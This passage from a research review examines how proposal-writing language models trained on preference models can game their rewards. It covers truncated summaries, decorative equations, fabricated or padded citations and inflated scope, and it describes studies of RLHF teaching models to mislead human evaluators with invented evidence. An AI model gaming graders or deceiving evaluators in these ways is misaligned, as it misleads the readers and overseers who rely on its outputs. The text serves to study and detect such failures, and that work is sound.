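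The model learned to write one-sentence summaries, while real abstracts in the collection are about 300 tokens (word fragments) long. One summary said only that the researchers tested how spatial memory formation affects synaptic plasticity in fruit-fly larvae. It scored 8 out of 8 because it stated or implied every property. As control over the properties improved, similarity to the real abstracts fell sharply. The run began with a KL penalty of 0.2, nominally 200 times the weight that Tong and colleagues used, although the two setups are not directly comparable.

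Like the rubric of Goel and colleagues, which made plans longer, this reward counts items that the grader checks separately. The two probably had opposite results because Goel and colleagues' generator couldn't see its rubric, while Hu and colleagues' model knew all eight properties in advance. Once one sentence had covered all eight, a second could earn nothing more and might lead the grader to record a wrong value.

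Hu and colleagues fixed the problem by penalizing brevity. They sampled nine abstracts for each set of properties, kept the best match, and trained the model to imitate the selected abstracts alongside the reinforcement learning. The model then followed the required properties about as well as before, and its abstracts still resembled real ones.

### When more training stops improving quality

The shift formula describes how texts change, but not when the changes begin to hurt. Gao and colleagues measured this for chatbots with a large gold model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then optimized a chatbot against each preference model. The preference model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d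 for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peaks at d = a/(2b) and d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger preference models had a smaller b, which delays the peak in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

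Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the gap between the scores. If the preference model's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of any gain that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. In the citation example, that share is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²), or one fifth, which matches the 0.1 out of 0.5 calculated earlier. Optimization in this case is wasteful, but quality never falls. Quality falls only if the preference model misjudges texts unlike those it learned from. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which may always indicate quality in the training data but not in the very long answers that optimization produces.

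More recent experiments don't always find a decline. In the October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, the preference model's score kept climbing while the gold score levelled off, never falling more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They credit the KL penalty. The drop was 0.067 in an exploratory run with a weak penalty of 0.001, and at most 0.007 in runs with strong penalties. Their chatbots had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. *APLOT* (2025) reports best-of-n tests in which the gold scores of several preference models levelled off or fell once the KL divergence exceeded 2. Developers can therefore expect quality to stop improving at some point, but they can't count on a visible fall to warn them.

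Adding preference data pushes that point back only slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained preference models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the highest gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this square root by only 40%. Their theory implies that the useful KL divergence also grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues found a clearer benefit on a different measure. With best-of-64 selection, the unearned share of the gain fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000.

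In all three synthetic-label studies, by Gao, Aouad, Wang and their respective colleagues, the labels came from the same gold models that later measured quality, so more labels brought the preference model closer to that measure. More citation pairs would make a preference model better at predicting citations, so it would also learn any real advantage that fashionable topics or bold claims have in attracting them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between what labels record and what people want.

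### Would human readers notice?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training on human feedback makes people a weaker safeguard against what the preference model misses. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. The first was rewarded by preference models or similar models of human judgment, and the second for passing the two simplest available tests. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer and 10 minutes to judge a program, and were paid more for being right.

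After training, evaluators approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs, but hardly more of them were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% under the other. Wen and colleagues found that the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent but false arguments.

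These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and attribute much of the evidence to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they reran one experiment with corrections and a newer model, the reward hacking disappeared and accuracy rose above 70%. When they left in place one bug that truncated the text, the model learned little beyond chance, but the reward hacking still disappeared. They do not dispute that human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They reran only one setting and tracked reward and accuracy instead of recruiting new evaluators, so the effect on people remains unknown.

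The invented details in the study by Wang and colleagues are separate evidence that training can increase convincing falsehoods when a preference model favours them. However, a language model labelled those answers, so they don't show that people would be fooled. The experts recruited by Goel and colleagues noticed that the trained plans were less feasible but still preferred them overall. Readers of proposals may therefore notice an exaggerated feature without penalising it enough to change their choice.

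## Would the generator add mathematics that does no work?

Mathematical formalism in a proposal is decorative if deleting it would change neither the method nor any prediction. A symbol, an equation or a theorem can be decorative even if it is correct. An equation that repeats a clear sentence may still help some readers, so decoration isn't always a fault. It becomes a problem in training if the preference model rewards it, because adding symbols is much easier than improving a method.

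Suppose researchers propose to measure how far a model that reads medical scans misjudges the size of tumours. Doctors will re-measure some of the scans at two hospitals with equally many patients. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 4 mm at hospital A and 2 mm at hospital B, and each measurement costs $10 at A and $40 at B. To estimate the average error as precisely as the budget allows, the proposal sets the number of scans n at each hospital by a standard rule from survey sampling:

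n ∝ σ / √c

Here σ is the standard deviation and c the cost per scan. The rule gives a ratio of 4 to 1, so $8,000 buys 400 scans at A and 100 at B. Without the square root, the ratio would be 8 to 1, or about 533 scans and 67. The rule also predicts that the variance of the estimate will be 36% lower than with equal numbers of scans at both hospitals. The equation is useful because advice to "measure more scans where errors vary more and measuring is cheap" would not determine any of these figures.

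The same proposal might contain the line ŷ = f_θ(x, z), where ŷ is the estimated size, x the scan, z the radiologist's notes and θ the model's parameters. This restates in symbols that the model estimates tumour size from the scan and the notes. It doesn't specify the form of f, so no result could contradict it, and deleting it wouldn't change the study.

### Readers who cannot check the mathematics

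The cleanest experiment on decorative formalism, *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), used human readers. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through an online marketplace for small tasks. All reported a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience of reading research reports. Each rated the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about job prospects after prison. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for.

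The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The standard deviation of this difference between participants was 21.0, so the effect is small, at about 0.22 standard deviations. It varied with the participants' training:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
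| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The equation did not impress people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Eriksson's summary also counts medicine among the unaffected fields, but the 16 participants from medicine are too few to show that. The equation swayed people who had read over 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100, so experience of reading research gave no protection. The experiment had no version with an irrelevant sentence in plain words, so some of the gain could come from the extra length or from the mention of a model.

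Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) argue in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that unnecessary mathematics can impress machine-learning reviewers too, even though most of them have technical degrees. An experienced colleague told Lipton early in his PhD that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers tend to take even hard-to-decipher equations as a sign of technical depth. Lipton and Steinhardt use the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for prose and symbols mixed without tight links between them. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks. It includes a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, although the paper is mainly about non-convex ones. Other researchers later found the proof to be wrong. Steinhardt also faults a paper of his own for discussing "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had little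 to do with its algorithm.

Their paper supports its argument with chosen examples, so it can't show how often reviewers reward such material. The complaint is familiar enough to have inspired a parody, *From Zero to Hero* (2023), about software that over-complicates a paper's equations.

*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) predicts the acceptance of machine-learning papers from simple features, using one regression for submissions to the conference ICLR and another for papers from arXiv. One standard deviation more mathematical notation per 1,000 words was associated with an increase of 0.06 in the log-odds of acceptance at ICLR and 0.19 in the arXiv set. For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, those increases correspond to new chances of about 51.5% and 55%. Counts of words such as "Theorem" and "Proof" had smaller weights, 0.03 at ICLR and 0.06 in the arXiv set. Paper length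 had larger weights, 0.47 and 0.48.

If a preference model rewarded these features in the same proportions, and they varied independently, then by the shift formula from the previous section notation would grow an eighth to two fifths as much as length, measured in standard deviations. However, the weights are only correlations, and strong theoretical papers contain notation because they need it. The larger weight also comes from the less reliable labels, since Konan and colleagues treated an arXiv paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in its proceedings. Many of the accepted arXiv papers were uploaded after review, so reviewers may have requested some of their mathematics.

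### Citations may push the other way

Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, examined all 649 papers that three leading journals in ecology and evolution published in 1998. They compared the density of equations set on their own lines with the citations each paper had received by 2011, excluding self-citations and allowing for journal and length. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations overall and 35% fewer from non-theoretical papers, which supplied most of the citations. The 28% figure was the same among the 247 papers with at least one equation, so the result isn't just a difference between papers with and without mathematics.

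Long papers with many equations tended to attract more citations from other theoretical papers, but not enough to make up for the loss elsewhere. Equations in an appendix had no detectable effect, though the estimate is compatible with anything from 35% fewer citations to 52% more.

None of this shows that deleting equations would attract more citations. Papers with many equations are also more theoretical, and biologists may cite theory less however it is written.

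The evidence from physics is disputed. *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?* (Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas, 2015) found that citation counts in a leading physics journal vary too much to confidently blame mathematics for low ones. Higginson and Fawcett (2016) defended their approach in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*. The University of Exeter's *Even physicists are "afraid" of mathematics* reports their analysis of 2,000 physics articles, in which highly mathematical work again received less attention. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016) answered in *Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* that the data remain too noisy. The wide spread makes equation density useless for predicting one paper's citations, but there could still be a slight average trend, which would be enough to influence a preference model that learns from hundreds of thousands of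 pairs.

The nearest evidence for machine learning is about readability. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) compares the most and least cited tenths of NeurIPS papers. The most cited papers are slightly easier to read, with sentences 1.24 words shorter on average. Equations could well have a separate effect.

### Two judges, two directions

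A preference model trained on reviewers' scores might therefore reward formalism while one trained on citations penalises it. The two labels measure different things. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found only small correlations between reviewers' scores and citation rates within the accepted and within the rejected ICLR 2020 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) found no significant correlation between quality scores and later citations for papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014. Both comparisons were made within groups that reviewers had already sorted, which weakens any correlation. The labels agree better over the full range. Given two ICLR submissions from opposite extremes of reviewers' ratings, the citation-trained judge of Tong and colleagues usually picked the better-rated one.

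The direction may also depend on the field. In mathematics, a proof is often the whole contribution, and citations are a poor guide to what experts value. *Citations versus expert opinions* (2020) compared mathematical articles that experts had selected for special reviews with highly cited ones, and found that the two selections shared less than 3% of their variance. In ecology, a citation-trained judge that reads full proposals would probably discourage equations in the main text but might not affect those in appendices. In machine learning, a reviewer-trained judge would probably encourage notation slightly. Nobody has trained both judges and compared the resulting generators, so these are predictions.

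It is uncertain whether training would push Tong and colleagues' generator toward more mathematics or less. Most of their training pairs come from physics, where the citation evidence is disputed. Their judge also reads only titles and abstracts, so it could learn a preference from wording associated with mathematical papers, such as "we prove" or "closed-form solution", but not from the equations that Fawcett and Higginson counted.

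### Do language models reward equations?

Searches of arXiv for 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varies the equations in a text, keeps the research the same and measures a language model's score. Two related studies suggest that the question is worth testing. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, compared reviews by GPT-5-mini with human reviews of 1,441 machine-learning papers. The model's reviews emphasised empirical rigour and technical implementation more than the human reviews did, and novelty and clear presentation less. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that a GPT model's reviews referred to equations, figures, tables and sections much more often than human reviews did. Neither result shows that adding an equation raises a score, and a reviewer can mention an equation in order to criticise it.

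A judge that reads page images instead of text could also respond to how mathematics looks. On ICLR papers, Konan and colleagues' image-based model predicted acceptance with 68.3% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for their text-based model. When they shrank each paper into a single image, accuracy fell by 2.2 points, even though the untrained version of the model could recover only about 30% of the text from such images. They suspect that visual presentation contributes to the predictions, but they can't separate its effect from that of the text that remains readable, and they didn't test typeset equations separately.

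### Checking whether an equation matters

Four checks can help a developer find unnecessary mathematics. Each can give the wrong result on a proposal whose main contribution is mathematical, such as a plan to prove that an algorithm needs fewer samples than previously shown.

**A developer can delete the formalism or put it into words, then rescore the proposal.** If deleting ŷ = f_θ(x, z) lowers the score, the preference model is rewarding decoration, or perhaps length. Replacing the equation with an equally long neutral sentence helps to separate the two. Deleting the sampling rule should lower the score, because the proposal loses information. Putting the rule into words ("in proportion to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the cost") keeps the information, so a large drop would suggest that the model rewards notation itself. Deleting the sample-size proof removes the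 contribution, and putting it into words may make it unreadable, so a lower score is justified either way. A developer can instead insert an irrelevant equation, as Eriksson did. This leaves the real mathematics intact, and a sound judge should not raise the score.

**An equation is useful if an experiment or decision depends on it.** The number of scans the doctors measure depends on the sampling rule, but nothing in the plan depends on f_θ. A generator could learn to claim that every equation "guides the experimental design", so it is safer to alter the equation and see whether the plan has to change, as the scan numbers did when the square root was removed. Taken literally, this check could reject the sample-size proof, since there may be no experiment that depends on it. For mathematical proposals, the check should also accept a later step of the proof that depends on the equation, or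 a conclusion that would fail if the equation were false.

**A developer could check symbols and derivations for consistency.** Every symbol needs a definition, units must match and each step must follow from the previous ones. This check would catch Eriksson's equation at once, but f_θ would pass because it contains too little to be inconsistent. An honest mathematical proposal may fail because of a repairable slip, or because it states a conjecture that the project is meant to prove. Simple software can find undefined symbols, but checking a derivation is harder. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes tests in which researchers altered papers' findings, conclusions or results so that the logic no longer held, and automatic reviewers missed the faults. The researchers did not alter equations, and newer models may do better, but a developer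 should test a model on planted errors before relying on it to check derivations.

**A domain expert could read a random sample of proposals.** The expert needs training in the relevant mathematics, since Eriksson's well-read participants were no harder to impress than the others. If one proposal in ten contains decorative formalism, a sample of 30 will include at least one such proposal about 96% of the time. Experts are also the best judges of the sample-size proof, because they can tell whether the result would be new, plausible and useful. They may still favour mathematics for its apparent depth, as Lipton and Steinhardt warn, so it helps if they write down what each equation contributes before they rate the whole proposal. However, penalising every equation might make proposals harder to carry out. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) found that other researchers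 reproduced machine-learning papers faster when the papers had a moderate number of equations, up to about five per page, than when they had none. This is only a correlation.

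## Would it add citations that support nothing?

A reference should let readers check a claim or trace it to its source. In the tumour study from the previous section, the decision to re-measure 400 scans at one hospital and 100 at the other depends on how much the model's errors vary at each. Suppose the proposal cites a pilot study for those figures. A generator could spoil this in four ways:

- It could invent a pilot study that doesn't exist.
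- It could cite a real paper on detecting tumours that says nothing about errors in measuring them.
- It could cite the pilot study and then add five more papers that repeat its figures.
- It could cite a review in a famous journal that mentions the figures in passing, and leave out the pilot study that measured them.

A judge that counts references without opening them gives each of these failures the same credit as a well-chosen reference. In the earlier example, where a small reward per citation raised the average from 10 to 18, the reward didn't depend on what the eight extra papers contained. The failures also take less work to produce than good references, because a generator has to search and read to find the right pilot study but can invent one in a single line.

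### Post-trained models already invent references

A proposal generator usually starts from a model that has already gone through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor (the base model) into an assistant. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether those stages make invented references more common. The study put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to four checkpoints from each of three families of open models: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, a version then trained on preferences, and the final release. The models had to cite from memory. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

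The questions were split equally among well-known sources, real but obscure ones, and sources that don't exist. For questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with an invented reference rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final releases. The base models look better than they are because they rarely cited anything. One gave citations in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its final release.

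Compared with the base models, the odds of an invented reference were about 10 times higher after the imitation stage, which uses no reward, and 17 times higher after preference training. Reward hacking during preference training could therefore explain only the smaller part of the increase.

Changing only the prompt gave a clearer result. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, the share of answers with invented references rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models and fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points, or 33.5 in the registered analysis, before Naboulsi corrected an error in how it confirmed real citations. With three more checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points. One of these, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, invented references more often when asked for citations, as the post-trained models did. Length doesn't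 explain the effect, since asking for a long answer, with no mention of sources, produced far fewer invented references.

But instruction-following alone could explain this. A model that can't recall two suitable papers can obey a request for two only by inventing them, even if training never rewarded invention. The result of another prompt fits this explanation. When Naboulsi told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, 32% of answers included any citation, compared with 68% under a neutral prompt.

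The main registered prediction also failed. Naboulsi expected post-training to increase invention most for obscure sources, where a real answer exists but the model probably doesn't know it. But invention rose about as steeply for well-known sources, and with fifteen checkpoints the estimated increase was slightly larger for them. The twelve-checkpoint study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, and the fifteen-checkpoint study had an 83% chance.

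Naboulsi then built a simple preference model that used only four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors' names and the venues looked. It ranked the final release's answer above the base model's in 86% of 3,600 pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the rate fell to 51.6%. Naboulsi concludes that the number of citations drives the preference and that plausible appearance adds almost nothing.

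The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second isn't. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. Counting each tie as half a win gives the 51.6%. The post-trained answer won 38 of the 48 pairs that the other features could decide. A judge might therefore reward references for looking plausible as well as for being numerous.

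The measurements are rough because a language model with web search decided which references were invented, and only Naboulsi labelled references to check it. The model caught 78% of the invented references in that check. It never used its category for real works that don't support the claim, so the study provides no evidence about that failure. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", since only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle it. A proposal generator probably has the habit of inventing references before training on proposals begins, so a preference model that favours references could amplify it.

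### Do people and judges reward extra references?

The best evidence about people comes from chatbots that search the web. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes in which users chose between two chatbots' answers to their own question. They modelled the votes as

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × x

where x is the difference between the answers in some feature, in standard deviations. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. Between two equally strong chatbots, an advantage of one standard deviation would therefore raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. For length, β was 0.334, which gives about 58%.

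For roughly 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model open the cited pages and compare them with the claims. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Such votes would give a preference model little training signal about whether a reference supports the claim.

These are only correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. Some of the citations counted as irrelevant nearly supported the claim, but the claim went slightly beyond the source. Models that reason before answering also cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet users generally preferred them. Experts judging proposals in their own field might also spot an irrelevant citation more easily than the public does.

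Language-model judges seem less swayed by citations. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 380 pairs of answers, added citations and other signs of authority to the worse answer, and removed them from the better one. After these changes, a judge's correct choice became wrong in 3.1% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.6% for o4-mini, but in 28.2% for the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two recent preference models changed about 3.5% of their verdicts. Qwen3-8B, from the same family as Tong and colleagues' judge, changed 12.9%, compared with 41.2% when the worse answer was made longer.

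*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that inserting one plausible academic citation changed the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave by only about 0.02 points on a ten-point scale, across nine sets of questions. Signs of poor authority lowered its scores by 0.79, so a judge may penalise weak sourcing without rewarding extra sourcing. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) describes a cruder attempt, in which genuine references were appended to each answer. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave didn't rise, and it often called the references unnecessary.

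None of these tests reproduces training conditions. Zhou and colleagues started from pairs that differed in quality, whereas the ideas compared in training may be nearly equal. Xu and colleagues added a single citation, but a generator can try thousands of combinations and keep whatever works. A generator can also learn to attach each reference to a specific claim, which should look less suspicious than a list at the end.

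There is less evidence that a source's prestige matters. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) found that real and fabricated citations both made seven language models hallucinate more, but the prestige of the cited venue made almost no difference. Users in Search Arena even tended to prefer answers citing community blogs and technology sites over those citing Wikipedia.

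Generators trained against preference models built from human votes are the most likely to pad their proposals with references. Generators have less to gain from padding when the grader is a capable prompted model.

### Search tools reduce invention without ending it

A generator that can look papers up has less need to invent them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten search-equipped systems, mostly models from 2025. They counted an address as hallucinated if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no record of it. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses were hallucinated.

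Citing more pages didn't make the citations more reliable. Google's deep research agent, which searches in many steps before writing a report, cited 113 web addresses per question. About 15 of them (13.3%) were hallucinated and pointed to pages that don't exist. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per question and hallucinated 3.5% of them, so a long report doesn't have to be as unreliable as Google's.

Human reviewers don't reliably catch invented references either. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identifies 30 of them in 14 published papers on computing education. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. A preference model trained on reviewers' decisions would therefore learn from labels that seldom reflect whether the references exist.

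### The cheapest check moves the problem

The easiest check is to look up each reference in databases such as Crossref and PubMed. When three models could call a link checker written by Rao and colleagues, the share of their links confirmed broken fell to under 1%. Bibliographic references are harder to check. In a test on 50 citations, Naboulsi's database lookup matched only 46% of the human labels, partly because it couldn't distinguish nonexistent works from ones the databases didn't cover. Adding a language model with web search raised agreement to 96%, although labeling every reference real would have matched 88% of the labels in the same sample.

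The reward also needs a rule for references that the lookup can't confirm or rule out. If these references earn credit, the generator can raise its score by citing works that are hard to find, but if they count as invented, it loses credit for citing real books and court opinions that the lookup can't verify.

Even a perfect lookup would leave three of the four failures in place. Suppose each reference adds 0.05 to the reward and each invented one subtracts 1. The penalty strongly discourages inventing references, but nothing discourages adding more real ones. A single search returns dozens of real papers, and each adds 0.05 even if it has nothing to do with the claim. Training would probably replace invented references with real but irrelevant ones, which are harder for a reader to spot because the link works and the title looks plausible.

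Developers of search agents already guard against something similar. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls it "citation hacking" when an agent cites every document it retrieves to be sure of including the necessary ones, and its reward penalises irrelevant citations. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) simply penalises more than 3.5 citations per source. A fixed limit stops the worst padding but doesn't penalise padding below the limit.

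### Checking support without discouraging citation

The next check takes more compute because a model has to read the source. It splits the proposal into claims, finds the passage each citation refers to, and judges whether it supports the claim. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains agents to write research reports, gives full support a score of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0.

The wording of such a check matters. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a claim can count as fully supported when the source backs "most" of its information, so a sentence with one exaggerated number might pass. Its citation reward is

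0.6 × support score + 0.4 × structure score

If the structure score doesn't depend on support, a report with well-formed citations that support nothing could still earn 0.4.

Rewarding the share of citations that support their claims could teach the generator to cite too little. Suppose ten claims in a proposal need a source. A version that cites a source for each claim, nine of which support their claims, scores 0.9. A version that cites one supporting paper for the most obvious claim and leaves the other nine uncited scores 1. The base models in Naboulsi's study benefited from a similar rule, since an answer without citations counted as free of fabrication.

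A developer can correct this by also measuring recall, the share of claims needing a source that have a good one. The usual way to combine the two is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of citations that hold up. The first version has a precision and recall of 0.9, so its F1 is 0.9. The second has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is only 0.18. *DR Tulu* includes a version of this idea by asking whether each uncited claim needs a citation.

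A generator could still raise its recall by making fewer claims that need sources. For example, it might leave out earlier work and describe only the proposed study. To prevent this, a developer can list in advance what the proposal must document, such as the basis for its sample size, and combine the citation check with the literature search used to test novelty.

### Removing a reference to see what changes

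Support checks miss redundant references, because five papers that repeat the same figure all support it. A check that takes more work is to remove a reference, along with whatever the proposal drew from it, and see whether the argument or the plan has to change. Removing the fifth of those papers would change nothing, but removing the pilot study would leave the tumour proposal with no basis for measuring four times as many scans at one hospital as at the other.

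If two papers report the same figure, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a check that tests each reference separately would reject both. A developer should leave out each unnecessary reference before testing the next, so that the last paper with the figure stays. Even then the check can be too strict, because two independent studies that agree are better evidence than one. The developer should therefore also test whether removing a reference makes the claim less certain.

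Removing each reference in turn and rereading the proposal takes too much compute to do for every proposal during training. With 4,000 seed papers, eight proposals per paper and 18 references per proposal, a single pass would need 576,000 removals and as many rereadings. The test is more practical on a random sample, or on the proposals that win most often.

Removal can still miss a reference chosen for prestige, since the famous review may be the only source the proposal gives for its figures. A developer can replace it with the pilot study and see whether the preference model's score falls. The developer can also score the same proposal with author and journal names visible and then hidden. If the score changes, the preference model is rewarding prestige. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) uses a similar design for recommendations,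 keeping each paper's content fixed and varying only the signs of its authority.

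## Would it promise more than a project can deliver?

A proposal has scope inflation when it contains more aims, datasets, methods or promised consequences than its budget, time and staff allow. An unneeded experiment can take up weeks of work, even though each addition may look as harmless as one more reference, which wastes only minutes of a reader's time.

A researcher deciding whether to add an experiment has to weigh what it would show against what else they could do in the same weeks. A generator can add the experiment in one sentence, and nobody has to run it during training. If the judge gives the experiment any credit, the reward rises, however much work it would take.

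A proposal's scope can grow in three ways, each of which can happen without the others. Breadth is the number of questions, datasets and conditions in the plan. Technical complexity is how elaborate the method for a single question is. Claimed importance is the consequences claimed for the results. The tumour study could become broader by adding ten hospitals or more complex by passing each scan through a chain of five models, or its claimed importance could grow with a promise to transform cancer care.

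People also exaggerate the importance of their research. *On the pitfalls of peer review*, an opinion article, describes scientists who echo a funder's goals by promising several drugs for diseases such as stroke or dementia, when their research is only remotely related. It argues that this mismatch damages an applicant's credibility and therefore the chance of funding. A generator has no reputation to protect, so it is penalized for overpromising only if the judge marks the proposal down.

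### Evidence from trained generators

The closest direct evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, whose trained model won only 36.4% of comparisons on feasibility. That criterion measured needless complexity rather than ambition itself, since the experts' instructions allowed difficult steps if the plan justified them. The trained model also had little chance to become more ambitious, because each prompt fixed the research goal. For example, the printed goal on tool documentation requires a fully automated system that scales to many tools, but specifies no budget, deadline or staff.

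Training can also narrow a proposal. Gu and colleagues show two ideas generated for the same request, which was about environments where language models learn to use tools. Before training, the generator proposed developing environments with changing states and several interacting agents. After training, it proposed only a comparison between environments with explicit and implicit rules for how their state changes. The preference model's score rose from 3.27 to 4.64. This is a single chosen example, and the preference model was trained on ratings that included feasibility, but it shows that a narrower question can score higher.

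### What funding panels reward

Grant reviewers should reject plans that nobody could carry out, so a preference model trained on their scores might discourage scope inflation. *Common Problems Identified During Peer Review*, a list from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality of faults that lead to uncompetitive scores, includes "Overly ambitious research plan; volume of proposed work unrealistic". It also includes too little detail and research issues that are more complex than the applicant describes. An applicant would probably fix both by adding material, so reviewers' complaints give applicants reasons both to cut material and to add it. The list doesn't show how common each complaint is.

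The more careful evidence concerns novelty, not scope. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 150 short proposals on endocrine disease to 142 medical researchers, who scored each proposal's impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. A librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords. The team then measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

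Scores rose with novelty at first but fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight line fitted to the data puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel one. This estimate comes from the 689 evaluations of proposals by the host university's staff, for which the researchers had full background data. Novelty can't be assigned at random, so very novel proposals may have been weaker in other ways. However, adding more controls for the applicants' publication records didn't change the estimate.

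This is weak evidence about overpromising, because the competition asked for hypotheses and the evaluators scored impact, not whether the work would fit a budget. Novelty is also separate from scope, since a very broad proposal can consist entirely of familiar parts and a highly novel one may need only a single experiment. An earlier working paper by the same researchers, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), could relate only a minority of the novelty penalty to a belief that novel proposals were less feasible. A generator trained on such scores could therefore learn to stick to familiar ideas and still propose too much work.

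Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested whether reviewers become more cautious when they see one another's scores. In two grant competitions, 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals, and most then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers. Compared with reviewers who saw scores close to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. This imbalance is less certain than these figures suggest, because among middling initial scores, which the experimenters could contradict in either direction, the cut was 0.63 and the rise 0.56. The gap widened again, to 0.91 against 0.51, when the analysis compared evaluations by the same reviewer.

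Lane and colleagues call a project conservative if it has few weaknesses, rather than the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. They did not measure scope, but if panels do favour projects with few weaknesses, extra components are a liability. Suppose each component independently has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that reviewers notice. The chance of at least one visible flaw is then 27% for a plan with three components and 65% for a plan with ten.

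### Panels compared with citations

A preference model trained on citations is less likely to penalise broad proposals. Every paper in Tong and colleagues' training data describes completed work. If broad studies attract more citations, the model will learn to favour breadth, because the data leave out the broad studies that ran out of money. The model also compares papers on the assumption that both have already been published, so it does not assess whether the work is feasible.

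Panels score plans before anyone carries them out, so their labels can cover proposals that would have failed. But the applicants expected to do the work if they won, so few of them would promise as much as a generator, which doesn't have to carry out its plans. A preference model trained on panel scores might therefore score overloaded plans wrongly, because its training data would contain nothing like them. Panel scores are also harder to collect. The experiments of Boudreau, Lane and their colleagues covered 247 proposals in total, compared with the 720,341 pairs of papers used for the citation judge.

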